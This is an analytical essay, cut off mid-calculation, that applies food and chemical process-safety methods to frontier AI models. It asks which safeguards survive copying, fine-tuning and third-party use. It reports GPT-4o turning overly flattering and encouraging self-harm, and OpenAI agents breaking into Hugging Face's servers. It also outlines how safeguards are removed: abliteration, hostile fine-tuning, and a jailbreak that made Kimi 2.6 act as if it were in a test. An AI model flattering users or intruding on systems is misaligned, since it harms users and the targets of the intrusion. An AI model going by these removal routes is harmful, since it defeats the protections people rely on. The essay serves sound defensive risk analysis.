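# Which safety controls on frontier AI models survive copying, fine-tuning and use by others

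## Model weights, fine-tuning and the methods of process safety

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for misuse, and can withdraw the model altogether. Some of these safety controls are part of the model itself, while others belong to the service through which customers reach it. The difference begins to matter at a handover, when someone other than the developer copies, modifies or runs the model.

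Food and chemical producers have long had a similar problem. They must make a product safe before it leaves the premises, because they have little control over it afterwards. Engineers in those industries developed methods for finding hazards, choosing the steps at which to control them, and checking that the controls work. These methods are not established practice for training and releasing AI models. Applying them there means extrapolating from their published principles, and they fit imperfectly.

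### Weights, and who holds them

A language model computes with a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some. The same weights hold both the model's knowledge and its tendency to decline, so there is no separate safety component that a later holder would have to leave in place.

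Suppose a developer has trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens and wants to publish the weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. One data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need some 800 years for this, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once. At two bytes per weight, the trained model is a 200-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive.

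Someone who uses a model through a service never receives that file. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, and the developer can look at both. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026. Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so in part because every request passed through its system.

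An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are public. Users run it on their own hardware, so the developer cannot log or filter its use, or switch it off. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless". He is plainly right about controls that run in the developer's service, but the claim needs evidence for controls trained into the weights, and the answer may differ from one control to another. Withholding the weights also has drawbacks. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

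Handovers differ in what the developer still holds afterwards. The simplest is an exact copy of the weights, which the developer may publish, an employee or partner may leak, or an intruder may steal. In each case, the copy starts with whatever safeguards the original weights contain. A developer who publishes the weights can choose the version and test it first. A thief might take an earlier version without any safety training, and the developer may not learn of the theft.

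A holder who changes the weights creates a modified copy, and can pass it on to people who change it again. In a hosted fine-tune, a customer supplies data and the developer does the extra training on its own machines. The customer can use the altered model but never receives its weights, and the developer can inspect the data, test the result and shut it down. A third party can also build a product around a model, adding its own instructions, documents and tools. If the builder rents the model through the developer's service, the developer's filters still run, but the developer sees the builder's account and usually not the product's users. If the builder runs its own copy, the developer sees nothing.

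### Ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It can change every weight, but only slightly. If the holder of the example model fine-tunes it on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the 10 million tokens require 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about one part in 1.7 million of the original training, and would take four hours on the chip that would have needed 800 years for the original run. Memory is the tighter constraint. A common training set-up keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for the example model, so the holder would need to rent a cluster of at least about twenty chips for a short time.

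Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. The holder freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers in the model, the adapter has two thin matrices, and the program adds their product to the original. With a width of 16, the two matrices contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32 per cent of the original's 100 million. If that share held throughout the example model, the adapter file would be about 640 megabytes. People can share this file separately from the model, and anyone who has the official weights can attach or remove it.

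Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the example model from 200 gigabytes to about 50, small enough to fit on a single large chip. It usually takes hours and needs little or no training data. Quantisation isn't meant to weaken safety controls, but it shifts every weight slightly, so the quantised model differs slightly from the one the developer tested.

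Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them number for number. The models need the same layout and in practice usually derive from the same original model. Merging requires no training, and an ordinary computer with enough memory can do it.

Distillation differs from the other methods because it does not change the original model. Someone collects the model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. This requires access to the answers but not the weights, so it can be done through a service. If the example model writes a billion tokens and a smaller, already trained model with 10 billion parameters learns from them, the writing takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations and the learning 6 × 10¹⁹. Together, that is about a forty-thousandth of the operations used in the original training. The second model learns some of the first model's abilities, and whether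 it also learns the first model's refusals depends on which answers the collector keeps.

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse by cancelling the internal pattern that produces refusals. It involves no retraining and is typically cheaper than fine-tuning. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News, though that count can include many versions of the same model.

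Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards, whatever the purpose. In a jailbreak, the attacker changes only the text that the model receives. Researchers at Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, jailbroke the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 in a week by interfering with its system instructions (the standing text that governs how it responds) and getting it to respond as if it were in a test environment. Attackers also jailbreak closed models, but the developers of those models have a chance of noticing.

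### Hazard analysis and critical control points

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is the food industry's method for preventing hazards during production. It dates from the 1960s. The Codex Alimentarius, the international collection of food standards, has recommended it since 1993, according to Tzachor's *Enhancing Food Safety in Supply Chains* (2024). The current Codex text is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes an American version, *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises the US departments of agriculture and health.

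A food hazard is a biological, chemical or physical agent that could make someone ill. The nearest equivalent for a model is a capability or behaviour that could cause harm. A critical control point is a step at which control can be applied and is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. A critical limit is the measured value that separates acceptable from unacceptable at that step. The seven principles are easiest to follow in a dairy that pasteurises milk in a continuous flow.

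1. Conduct a hazard analysis and identify control measures. Raw milk can carry bacteria that cause disease, and heat kills them.
2. Determine the critical control points. Heating is one, since nothing later in the dairy would kill the bacteria.
3. Establish validated critical limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory pasteurization for all milk and milk products in final package form* (1987), every particle of milk must reach, for example, 161 °F (72 °C) and stay there for 15 seconds. Richer or sweetened products need 5 °F more.
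4. Monitor each critical control point. The hot milk runs through a holding tube long enough to take 15 seconds, and a sensor reads its temperature.
5. Decide in advance on the corrective action for a missed limit. The Alabama Administrative Code describes the usual device: a valve that lets milk forward only at 72 °C or above and otherwise sends it back to the tank it came from.
6. Validate the plan, then verify that it is working. The FDA's Pasteurized Milk Ordinance requires a check of the thermometers against a reference instrument at installation and at least every three months.
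7. Keep records. The dairy keeps a chart of the temperature and of every change in the valve's position.

Two of the rules behind this list apply directly to AI models. Under the second principle, a step is not a critical control point if another step controls the same hazard. A developer might similarly reason that its model need not be safe in itself because a filter on the service will catch harmful output. That reasoning holds only while the filter is in place, and handing over the weights removes it. Codex Alimentarius also calls for changing the product or process if no step can control a significant hazard.

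The other rule is that the hazard analysis has to cover known unintended uses as well as intended ones. In the Codex example, the label on a soup mix says to add water and cook it, but people commonly stir the mix uncooked into a dip. A producer who knows this cannot rely on customers to cook the mix. By the same logic, a developer that publishes weights must also analyse the fine-tuned model, because it knows that some people will fine-tune the weights.

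HACCP concentrates on controlling production because testing the finished product is a weak way to find rare faults. According to NACMCF, tests for bacteria take too long to guide a production line, and reliably finding low levels of contamination would need more samples than anyone can take. If a fraction *p* of packages is contaminated and the producer tests *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one bad package in a thousand and 60 tests, that chance is under 6 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the producer would have to open about 3,000 packages. This is why the committee warns that product testing can give a false sense of security, and why pasteurised milk is judged by the time and temperature of heating rather than by a search for surviving bacteria. Product testing still has a smaller role as one of several checks that the system works.

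A finished AI model is harder to test than a batch of milk. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The formula above also assumes that consumers get bad packages by chance, whereas someone who wants a harmful answer from a model searches for inputs that produce it.

The sixth principle distinguishes validation from verification, which people often confuse. Validation shows that a control can work, as when laboratory studies establish that 15 seconds at 72 °C kills the relevant bacteria. Verification shows that the dairy applied the control and that it is working, which is the purpose of the thermometer checks. Either can fail without the other. A dairy that holds its milk at exactly 50 °C for 15 seconds, with perfect records, has verified a useless control, while one with the right target but a faulty thermometer has a valid control that it does not apply. The American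 committee treats validation as part of verification, whereas Codex separates them, which is clearer for AI models. An experiment in which a data filter removes a dangerous ability from a trial model validates the filter, but does not verify that the developer ran the same filter over all the data for the model it released. Codex also asks for a review of the system, and if necessary a new validation, after any change that could affect safety.

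### Other methods from process safety

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a chemical plant section by section and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each quantity that matters there. Combining "no" with "flow", for example, gives "no flow", and the team then asks what could cause that deviation and what it would lead to.

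STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding unsafe actions in a control loop, including those that cause accidents in which no component has failed. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the system as controllers that issue actions and receive feedback, and then identifies which actions would be unsafe (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because a rental company's anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, although every part worked as its designers intended. The handbook also reports that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods such as HAZOP found, and many more, but the comparison deserves some caution because Leveson and Thomas are leading proponents of the method. The control loop is the useful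 part of STPA here because handing over a model's weights cuts the loop in both directions, so the developer can no longer act on the model or receive feedback on how it behaves.

Layers of protection are several safeguards in a row, each able to stop an accident if the others fail. If one fails one time in ten, another fails one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a thousand. But failures are often not independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose ventilation system was meant to clear smoke after a battery malfunction but lost power because of the same malfunction. An input filter and an account monitor on a developer's service are not independent either, because both disappear when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

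Inherently safer design removes a hazard where possible instead of only guarding against it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* lists four strategies: substitute a less dangerous material, simplify the process, moderate its conditions, or minimise the quantity on site. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summarised the idea in the title of a lecture, "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". However, a safer design can move part of the risk elsewhere. A waterworks that replaces chlorine with bleach is safer, but the factory that makes the bleach may now need more chlorine.

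### Where a model differs from milk

All of these methods were developed for physical goods, but model weights can be copied without limit. A dairy makes a finite number of cartons, marks each with its lot number, and can recall them. Under the Codex Alimentarius, producers should have a recall procedure and test it in the field. Any milk the recall misses goes sour within weeks. A weights file, by contrast, does not spoil, and every copy works as well as the first. A developer can take down its own download page but cannot retrieve the copies others have already downloaded. Because a recall is not possible after publication, the developer has to find faults beforehand.

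The second difference is that some people deliberately try to remove a model's safeguards. They study the safeguards and share what they find, so a limit that held against last year's methods may fail against this year's. Jim Nightingale of Mindgard, quoted by CBS News, says that attackers "only have to find one way in". In a dairy, a heating time that killed bacteria last year will very probably kill them next year, because bacteria don't look for ways around it.

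Process safety has some controls against tampering. The FDA's ordinance requires the regulator to seal the computer that controls the pasteuriser, bars any other computer from overriding it, and requires a fresh test whenever somebody has broken the seal. This works because the machine is in a known building that an inspector can visit, but nobody can seal a file that is on thousands of private computers. A developer can try to make a safeguard in the weights hard to undo. Tamper resistance is the effort, data and computing needed to remove such a safeguard. A critical limit for the safeguard therefore has to state both how much of the hazard remains and how hard the testers tried to bring it back.

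## Finding the hazards between training and use by others

### Drawing the process

Under the Codex procedure, a food producer draws a flow diagram of its process before listing any hazards, then walks the production line to check the drawing. A model developer can draw the same kind of diagram but can walk only part of the line. For the example model, the steps are:

data collection → pretraining → post-training → evaluation → release → download → modification → redistribution → deployment

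Pretraining is the long training run over 17 trillion tokens, and post-training is the shorter run that adds refusals. The sequence of stages can branch or loop, since some people deploy the official weights unchanged and anyone can download a redistributed copy and modify it again. Someone who steals the weights after pretraining can modify a model that has not been through safety training or testing. A hosted model goes from evaluation to deployment, which the developer runs itself.

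| Step | Who can act | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer, its data suppliers, anyone who writes web pages | The developer can search all the documents by program and read a few |
| Pretraining | The developer | Prediction error and test scores as the run proceeds |
| Post-training | The developer, and contractors who write or grade answers | Sample answers, and how often the model refuses |
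| Evaluation | The developer, and outside testers it admits | Behaviour on the inputs they try |
| Release | The developer | The exact file that it publishes |
| Download | Anyone; the hosting site can remove the page | The site can count downloads but does not see their purpose |
| Modification | Whoever holds a copy | The holder sees everything, the developer nothing |
| Redistribution | The holder, and any site that hosts the changed copy | Anyone can inspect a public copy; a private transfer leaves no public trace |
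| Deployment | Whoever runs the copy, product builders, users | The operator can log requests; the developer cannot |

### Guide words at each step

A HAZOP team needs a stated intention for each step, because a deviation is a departure from that intention. At data collection, the intention might be that a filter removes documents that teach dangerous skills and keeps the rest. "Less" then means that hazardous documents pass the filter. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the example model learns from 17 billion documents. If one in a million is hazardous, there are 17,000 hazardous documents, and a filter that catches 99 per cent of them misses 170. "More" means that the filter also removes harmless documents. If it discards 1 per cent of them, the developer loses 170 billion tokens of ordinary text, probably including much useful biology and chemistry.

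The team then looks for causes. The filter may work badly in some languages, for instance, or miss a dangerous passage inside a long and otherwise dull document. Whether 170 documents are enough to teach the model anything is a question for an experiment, not for a meeting. The same exercise at six later steps might produce these entries:

| Step and intention | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
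|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: the model refuses dangerous requests | Other than | It refuses alarming words instead of dangerous requests | It turns away a defender and answers a politely worded attacker |
| Evaluation: testers try the model as others could modify it | No | They test only the official version | The developer knows nothing about the versions that people will make |
| Release: the developer publishes after seeing the results | Late | A serious result arrives after publication | The developer can take down its page, but the copies remain |
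| Modification: the holder teaches a new task and keeps the refusals | Less | The model refuses less often afterwards | The holder may deploy it without noticing |
| Redistribution: the copy has an accurate description | Other than | A changed file carries the original's name | Users assume it has safeguards that it lacks |
| Deployment: the model has the tools that the developer tested | More | The operator adds a web browser and a command line | The model can do things that no tester saw |

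*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the formal strategies for managing risk in systems built on language models. The method suits a chemical plant better because flow and temperature are already quantities. "Refuses dangerous requests" is not a quantity, so the team has to replace it with one, such as the share of a fixed set of requests that the model refuses, before the guide word "less" has a definite meaning.

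### The developer as a controller

A HAZOP team examines one step at a time, so it can miss problems that arise between steps. An STPA analyst lists the losses and hazards, then draws the control loops that link the steps. The developer of a hosted model is a controller. It acts on the model by adding filters, suspending accounts, retraining or shutting the service down, and it gets feedback from logs, complaints and tests. It chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the state of the system, known in STPA as the controller's process model. Many accidents begin when those beliefs are wrong.

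Suppose users of the example model find a wording that gets around its refusals. On a hosted service, the developer notices a run of odd requests in the logs, adds a filter rule, and checks the next day's logs to see whether the rule works. If the weights are public, people use the same wording on their own machines. The developer gets no logs from those machines, so it goes on believing that the refusals hold. It also has no filter on them that it could change.

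After releasing a model's weights, a developer still has limited ways to correct the model and learn how it is being used. The developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. The framework, a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, also describes sources of indirect feedback, such as misuse of comparable hosted models, modified copies on public sites, and incident reports that developers share with one another. From these a developer can learn what kinds of misuse are occurring, but not what a particular private copy is doing.

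Publishing the weights is therefore the last action over which the developer has full control, and it deserves the closest analysis. An STPA analyst considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

- The developer does not publish. This can do harm too: Hugging Face needed open-weight models to investigate the attack on its servers.
- The developer publishes a model whose dangerous abilities are within easy reach once someone removes the refusals.
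- The developer publishes at the wrong time, before its tests are complete.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon. Here the analysis is short, because publication cannot stop at all.

Whoever holds a copy of the model controls it, and can filter and log its use or switch it off, as the developer once could. The holder may not want to do these things, or may not know they are necessary. A complete diagram needs a separate control loop for each kind of holder.

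*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests how well STPA carries over to AI. The researchers applied it to three systems: a linear regression that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their sources ranged from a meeting with a developer and a published paper for the sepsis system to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different parts of its development and use.

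The four steps of STPA still applied, with adaptations that the researchers published as a guideline called PHASE. Analysts should count losses such as privacy and creative diversity as well as death and injury. They should also expect the controller and the controlled to swap roles. The sepsis alarm was meant to advise doctors, but in a hospital that obliged doctors to use it, the alarm would in effect control them. The method also found hazards that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, an alarm that passes an accuracy audit can still contribute to a death if the doctor misunderstands it.

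Across the cases, Rismani and colleagues found a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. After a handover, people the developer has never met do the retraining. The study is weaker evidence on whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods. Its lead author carried out the analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts, but did not compare them with another analysis of the same systems. The team also chose cases in which it could work closely with the developers, which nobody could do with all the holders of a published model.

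In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used STPA to check an existing safety argument. Besides technical causes, he found human and organisational ones, such as security staff without the authority to enforce a shutdown. He thinks unstructured analysis may miss such causes, but that other systematic methods might find them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that few teams use any of these methods on machine-learning products. They attribute this to the time and expertise hazard analysis takes, and propose that language models do part of an STPA under human oversight.

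### Who changes the model

The last four steps of the process depend on people the developer does not choose. Tse and colleagues sort these people into four tiers. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine with several chips and use public tools for fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and model editing. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build elaborate systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

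Tse and colleagues argue that assessing the tiers one at a time can understate the danger from ordinary users. These users cannot remove the example model's refusals themselves, but someone more capable can remove them and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

Very few people have to do this. Suppose 1,000 holders of the example model have the necessary skill, and each has a one in 200 chance of publishing a stripped copy. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Making the safeguards harder to remove reduces the number of people who can remove them and delays the first stripped copy, but it doesn't protect against people who download that copy once it is public. Hardware is still an obstacle for the very largest models, which is why the framework associates their misuse mainly with well-resourced actors. It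 is less of an obstacle for the example model, whose quantised version fits on one large chip that an ordinary user could rent.

Four tiers are too few for designing a test, because people with the same technical skill can differ in everything else. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes an attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication, from typing prompts to extending what the field can do
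- prior knowledge of the harmful subject
- organisational capacity, from a lone actor to an institution of a hundred people or more
- infrastructure, such as laboratories and computers
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

Each attribute has five levels, except infrastructure, which has four. Zhang took some of the boundaries between levels from records of real attacks. In one study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, for example, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money.

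Zhang also read the safety policies of twelve frontier developers to see what kinds of attacker they had in mind. Some policies used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, had mostly published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release. The taxonomy began as a master's project, and no developer has yet reported trying it on a release decision. For now, its main use is getting developers to write down assumptions that would otherwise stay vague.

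The two schemes differ on how much skill it takes to remove a model's safeguards. Zhang puts abliteration at the fourth of five technical levels, while Tse and colleagues put model editing with public tools in the second of four tiers. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face suggest that the lower estimate is closer. Either way, once a modified model is republished, people with the least skill can use it even though they could not have made it, so a developer cannot safely judge the danger by an attacker's own skill.

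### Misuse and accident

Some holders weaken safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets reduced a model's safety. A travel company, for example, might fine-tune the example model on its customer correspondence. It would check whether the model handles refunds correctly but would have no reason to ask it about explosives. If the fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, the company may put the model on its website without knowing.

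Losing safeguards by accident may leave the weights much the same as removing them on purpose, but different controls would help. The travel company would probably read a warning, run a test if the developer supplied one, and install a corrected version, while a criminal would ignore all three. Instructions and test kits are therefore reasonable controls for accidents but nearly useless against misuse. A developer that records both hazards as "loss of safeguards" could easily overestimate how much these controls help.

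Accident and misuse can also follow one another. The travel company makes the mistake, and a visitor to its website takes advantage of it.

### A worksheet for the example model

A hazard worksheet combines the diagram and the actors. For the example model, the first two rows use Zhang's illustrative attackers, and the third uses the travel company.

| Hazard | Who brings it about | Steps where it arises | What the developer sees after release | What to find out before release |
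|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory, under $1,000 and one to six months | Data collection supplies the knowledge; modification removes the refusals | Nothing, unless the stripped copy is public | How far the model, without its refusals, helps a trained person to plan and solve problems |
| Help with cyberattacks | Five criminals with rented infrastructure, $50,000 to $1 million and less than a week | Pretraining supplies the skill; modification removes the refusals; deployment adds tools | Perhaps reports of attacks, with little to connect them to the model | How far the model, without its refusals and with tools, speeds up research on a target |
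| Safeguards lost by an innocent fine-tuner | A travel company that adapts the model to its own correspondence | Modification weakens the refusals; deployment exposes the result to the public | Nothing, unless the company tests for it and reports back | How far refusals fall after fine-tuning on harmless data |

Zhang recommends different tests for the attackers in the first two rows, though a looser description might call both "moderately capable" and give them the same test. The microbiologist already knows most of the facts, so a biology quiz would reveal little. The test should measure help with planning, and its participants should have real expertise. The criminals lack knowledge of their target, so their test should measure how quickly the model supplies it over several sessions.

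In both rows the developer has to assess the model without its refusals. This applies even to Zhang's microbiologist, who can run a model but has not learned to alter one, because someone else may alter it. Under Tse and colleagues' more general framework, a developer judges open weights by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of them, but can judge a hosted model as it actually runs, with its filters and monitoring in place. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to release in open weights.

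The third row needs to be read with the other two, because the microbiologist might find what he wants on the travel company's website without using a stripped copy. Someone who fills in each row separately will miss that route, but a control diagram that includes the company and its visitors will show it.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

The worksheet covers only the three hazards someone thought of. If the example model is also unusually good at persuading people to hand over their savings, and nobody on the team considered that, the worksheet will have no row for it and nobody will test for it.

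Rismani and colleagues accept part of the objection, conceding that their guideline cannot ensure that an analysis is exhaustive and that the result depends on the analyst's own values and assumptions. They answer that a written list makes omissions visible. For example, the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework leaves out the danger that people lose control of an AI system, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse. A reader who disagrees knows exactly what to dispute. But a written list reveals the omission only of hazards that somebody has already imagined.

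An STPA analyst begins with losses rather than capabilities, and can list "people lose their savings" before anyone knows how a model might cause it. In HAZOP, applying the guide word "more" to the model's abilities at evaluation gives "the model can do more than the tests showed". That entry is worth having, although it does not identify what to test for. The person who decides on release can also write down what they do not understand about the system and the safety argument, and whether that matters, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). Several analysts with different backgrounds, working separately, will probably miss less than one analyst would.

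None of this guarantees a complete list of hazards, but that is no reason to prefer an unstructured discussion among experts, who can overlook the same hazards and may leave no record of what they considered.

The objection does have force in the choice between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer that hosts a model and keeps logs can discover a use it didn't foresee and respond. A data filter removes only the kinds of document that someone thought to look for, and a test of the weights covers only the abilities that someone thought to test. If an unlisted ability is discovered after publication, the developer can add a row to the worksheet for its next model, but the copies of this one will still have the ability. That is a good reason to run the example model as a service for a while and watch what people do with it before anyone can download the file.

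## Sorting controls by whether they survive a handover

A developer can predict which controls will still work after a handover by asking where each one operates and whether the new holder can switch it off. Service controls, such as output filters and the power to close accounts, run on the developer's own systems, around the model. Weight controls are lasting changes to the weights, such as those produced by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Outside controls operate apart from both the weights and the developer's systems. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens before shipping it, whichever model the customer consulted.

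*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes five types of protection that fit these groups fairly well. Limiting what a model knows and training how it behaves are weight controls. Automatic misuse detection and access restrictions are mostly service controls, and help for governments and other defenders is an outside control. According to the report, developers rely more on controls that act after deployment than on experimental ways of limiting a model's knowledge, because they can implement and assess the post-deployment controls more reliably. That is sensible for a hosted model, but most of those are service controls, so a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the controls it understands best.

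A few controls are hard to place. A probe is a small classifier that checks the numbers a model computes while running for patterns that accompany harmful output. It depends on the model's weights, so developers generally have to retrain it for each new version, but it is a separate program that a new holder can leave out. A new holder can also leave out the filter models that some developers publish beside their main model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. Security for the weights file is hard to place because it is meant to prevent a handover and has no effect after one. It protects the developer's own machines, so it is closest to a service control.

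### Twelve controls and four kinds of handover

In the table below, an exact copy means the official weights on someone else's hardware. In an innocent fine-tune, the holder trains a copy on harmless data. In a hostile one, the holder trains it to remove safeguards or restore dangerous knowledge. Third-party hosting means another company runs the official weights, unchanged, for its own customers. A control "survives" if it works as well as it did before the handover, even if it worked poorly then.

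| Control | Exact copy | Innocent fine-tune | Hostile fine-tune | Third-party hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Lost: they run on the developer's servers | Lost: the holder has only the weights | Lost: the holder leaves them out | Lost: the host may add its own |
| Account checks | Lost: the holder needs no account | Lost: the holder chooses the users | Lost: nobody checks the holder | Lost: the host sets its own rules |
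| Usage monitoring | Lost: the developer gets no logs | Lost: the developer gets no logs | Lost: the developer gets no logs | Lost: the host has the logs |
| Withdrawal | Lost: the copy keeps working | Lost: the copy keeps working | Lost: the copy keeps working | Weakened: the host may agree to stop |
| System prompts | Lost: the holder writes them | Lost: the holder writes them | Lost: the holder writes them | Lost: the host writes them |
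| Refusal training | Survives: same weights | Weakened: refusals can slip | Lost: dozens of examples may be enough | Survives: same weights |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge after training) | Survives: same weights | Weakened: harmless data can revive the knowledge | Lost: short training restores the knowledge | Survives: same weights |
| Data filtering | Survives: the gap is in the weights | Survives: harmless data leave the gap | Weakened: the holder can supply what is missing | Survives: same weights |
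| Watermarks in the weights | Survives: same weights | Weakened: the mark can become undetectable | Lost: determined holders can remove it | Survives: same weights |
| Licences | Unknown: breaches are hard to see | Unknown: breaches are hard to see | Lost: the holder ignores the terms | Survives: the developer can sue a known company |
| Weight security | Lost: the file is already out | Lost: the file is already out | Lost: the file is already out | Weakened: the host must guard the file too |
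| DNA-synthesis screening | Survives: the supplier checks the order | Survives: the supplier checks the order | Survives: the supplier checks the order | Survives: the supplier checks the order |

A developer can usually tell whether a service control survives a handover by checking where it runs. Weight controls have to be tested with experiments, and the results depend on who runs them. Casper and colleagues found that researchers who design tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of method, the best ones last for several hundred training steps.

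In the data-filtering row, "survives" refers only to what is in the weights. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that knew little about biological threats still answered questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or a scientific paper. Anyone who holds the weights can paste in a document or add a search tool. A host that compresses the weights to save money also changes them, so it should expect results closer to those for an innocent fine-tune.

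Holders do not always notice when a control is lost. Somebody who downloads the example model knows that it comes without the developer's filters, but the travel company may not know that its fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) as the personal view of its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, which the driver notices at once, from hidden failures, such as a flat spare, which the driver may discover only when the spare is needed. Weakened refusals are like the flat spare, because ordinary customers seldom make requests that the model should refuse.

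### Which steps are critical control points

A food producer would next go through its flow diagram and decide at which steps control is essential. A model developer can do the same for its own process, but it has to do so twice, because the essential steps differ between a hosted model and published weights. Help with biological weapons is one hazard that illustrates this.

During data collection, the developer can keep hazardous documents out of the training set. This is a critical control point if the developer publishes the weights, since nothing it does later is likely to remove the knowledge as durably. If it only ever hosts the model, filtering is useful but perhaps not essential, because later controls address the same hazard. Pretraining offers no separate control over what the model learns, but weight security becomes essential once the developer saves the first usable copy of the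 weights, because someone could steal it.

Post-training teaches a model to refuse some requests. On a hosted service, these refusals work together with filters and monitoring. In published weights, they still protect against misuse by people who run the official file and cannot or will not alter it. The developer cannot rely on them to prevent deliberate misuse, because later modification can undo them.

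Evaluation measures a model without changing it, so it is not itself a control. It informs the developer's decision about whether to release the model, and that decision is a control. If the results are poor, the developer can do more work on the model or keep hosting it instead of handing it over.

After release, other people control the remaining steps. A download site can remove the stripped copies it finds, which slows their spread but does not affect private copies. A filter may well be a critical control point in the plan of a company that serves the public. The developer cannot include that filter in its own plan, because it does not know whether the filter exists.

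So release is the developer's last chance to stop the hazard. Casper and colleagues describe two OpenAI models that show why. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was getting more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a correction but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

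Once a developer releases the weights, it can therefore no longer rely on service controls in its safety argument, however well they worked before. If it accepted some dangerous biology knowledge in the hosted example model because a classifier blocked nearly all the answers, it needs a new argument based on the weights alone, and should keep hosting the model if it can't make one.

Developers take a risk when they relax one control because another is strong, since the two may be separated in a handover. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a model with stronger behavioural training might need fewer restrictions on access. Conversely, a developer with a good filter may tolerate weaker refusals, perhaps because customers complain when the model declines harmless questions. If the developer later publishes that version of the model, other people can run it without the filter that compensated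 for its weak refusals.

### Multiplying the layers

Some invented figures give an idea of how much protection a handover can remove. Suppose the example model's refusals miss one dangerous request in ten, the output classifier misses one in twenty, and the monitoring team misses one in five. If the three fail independently, the chance that a request gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

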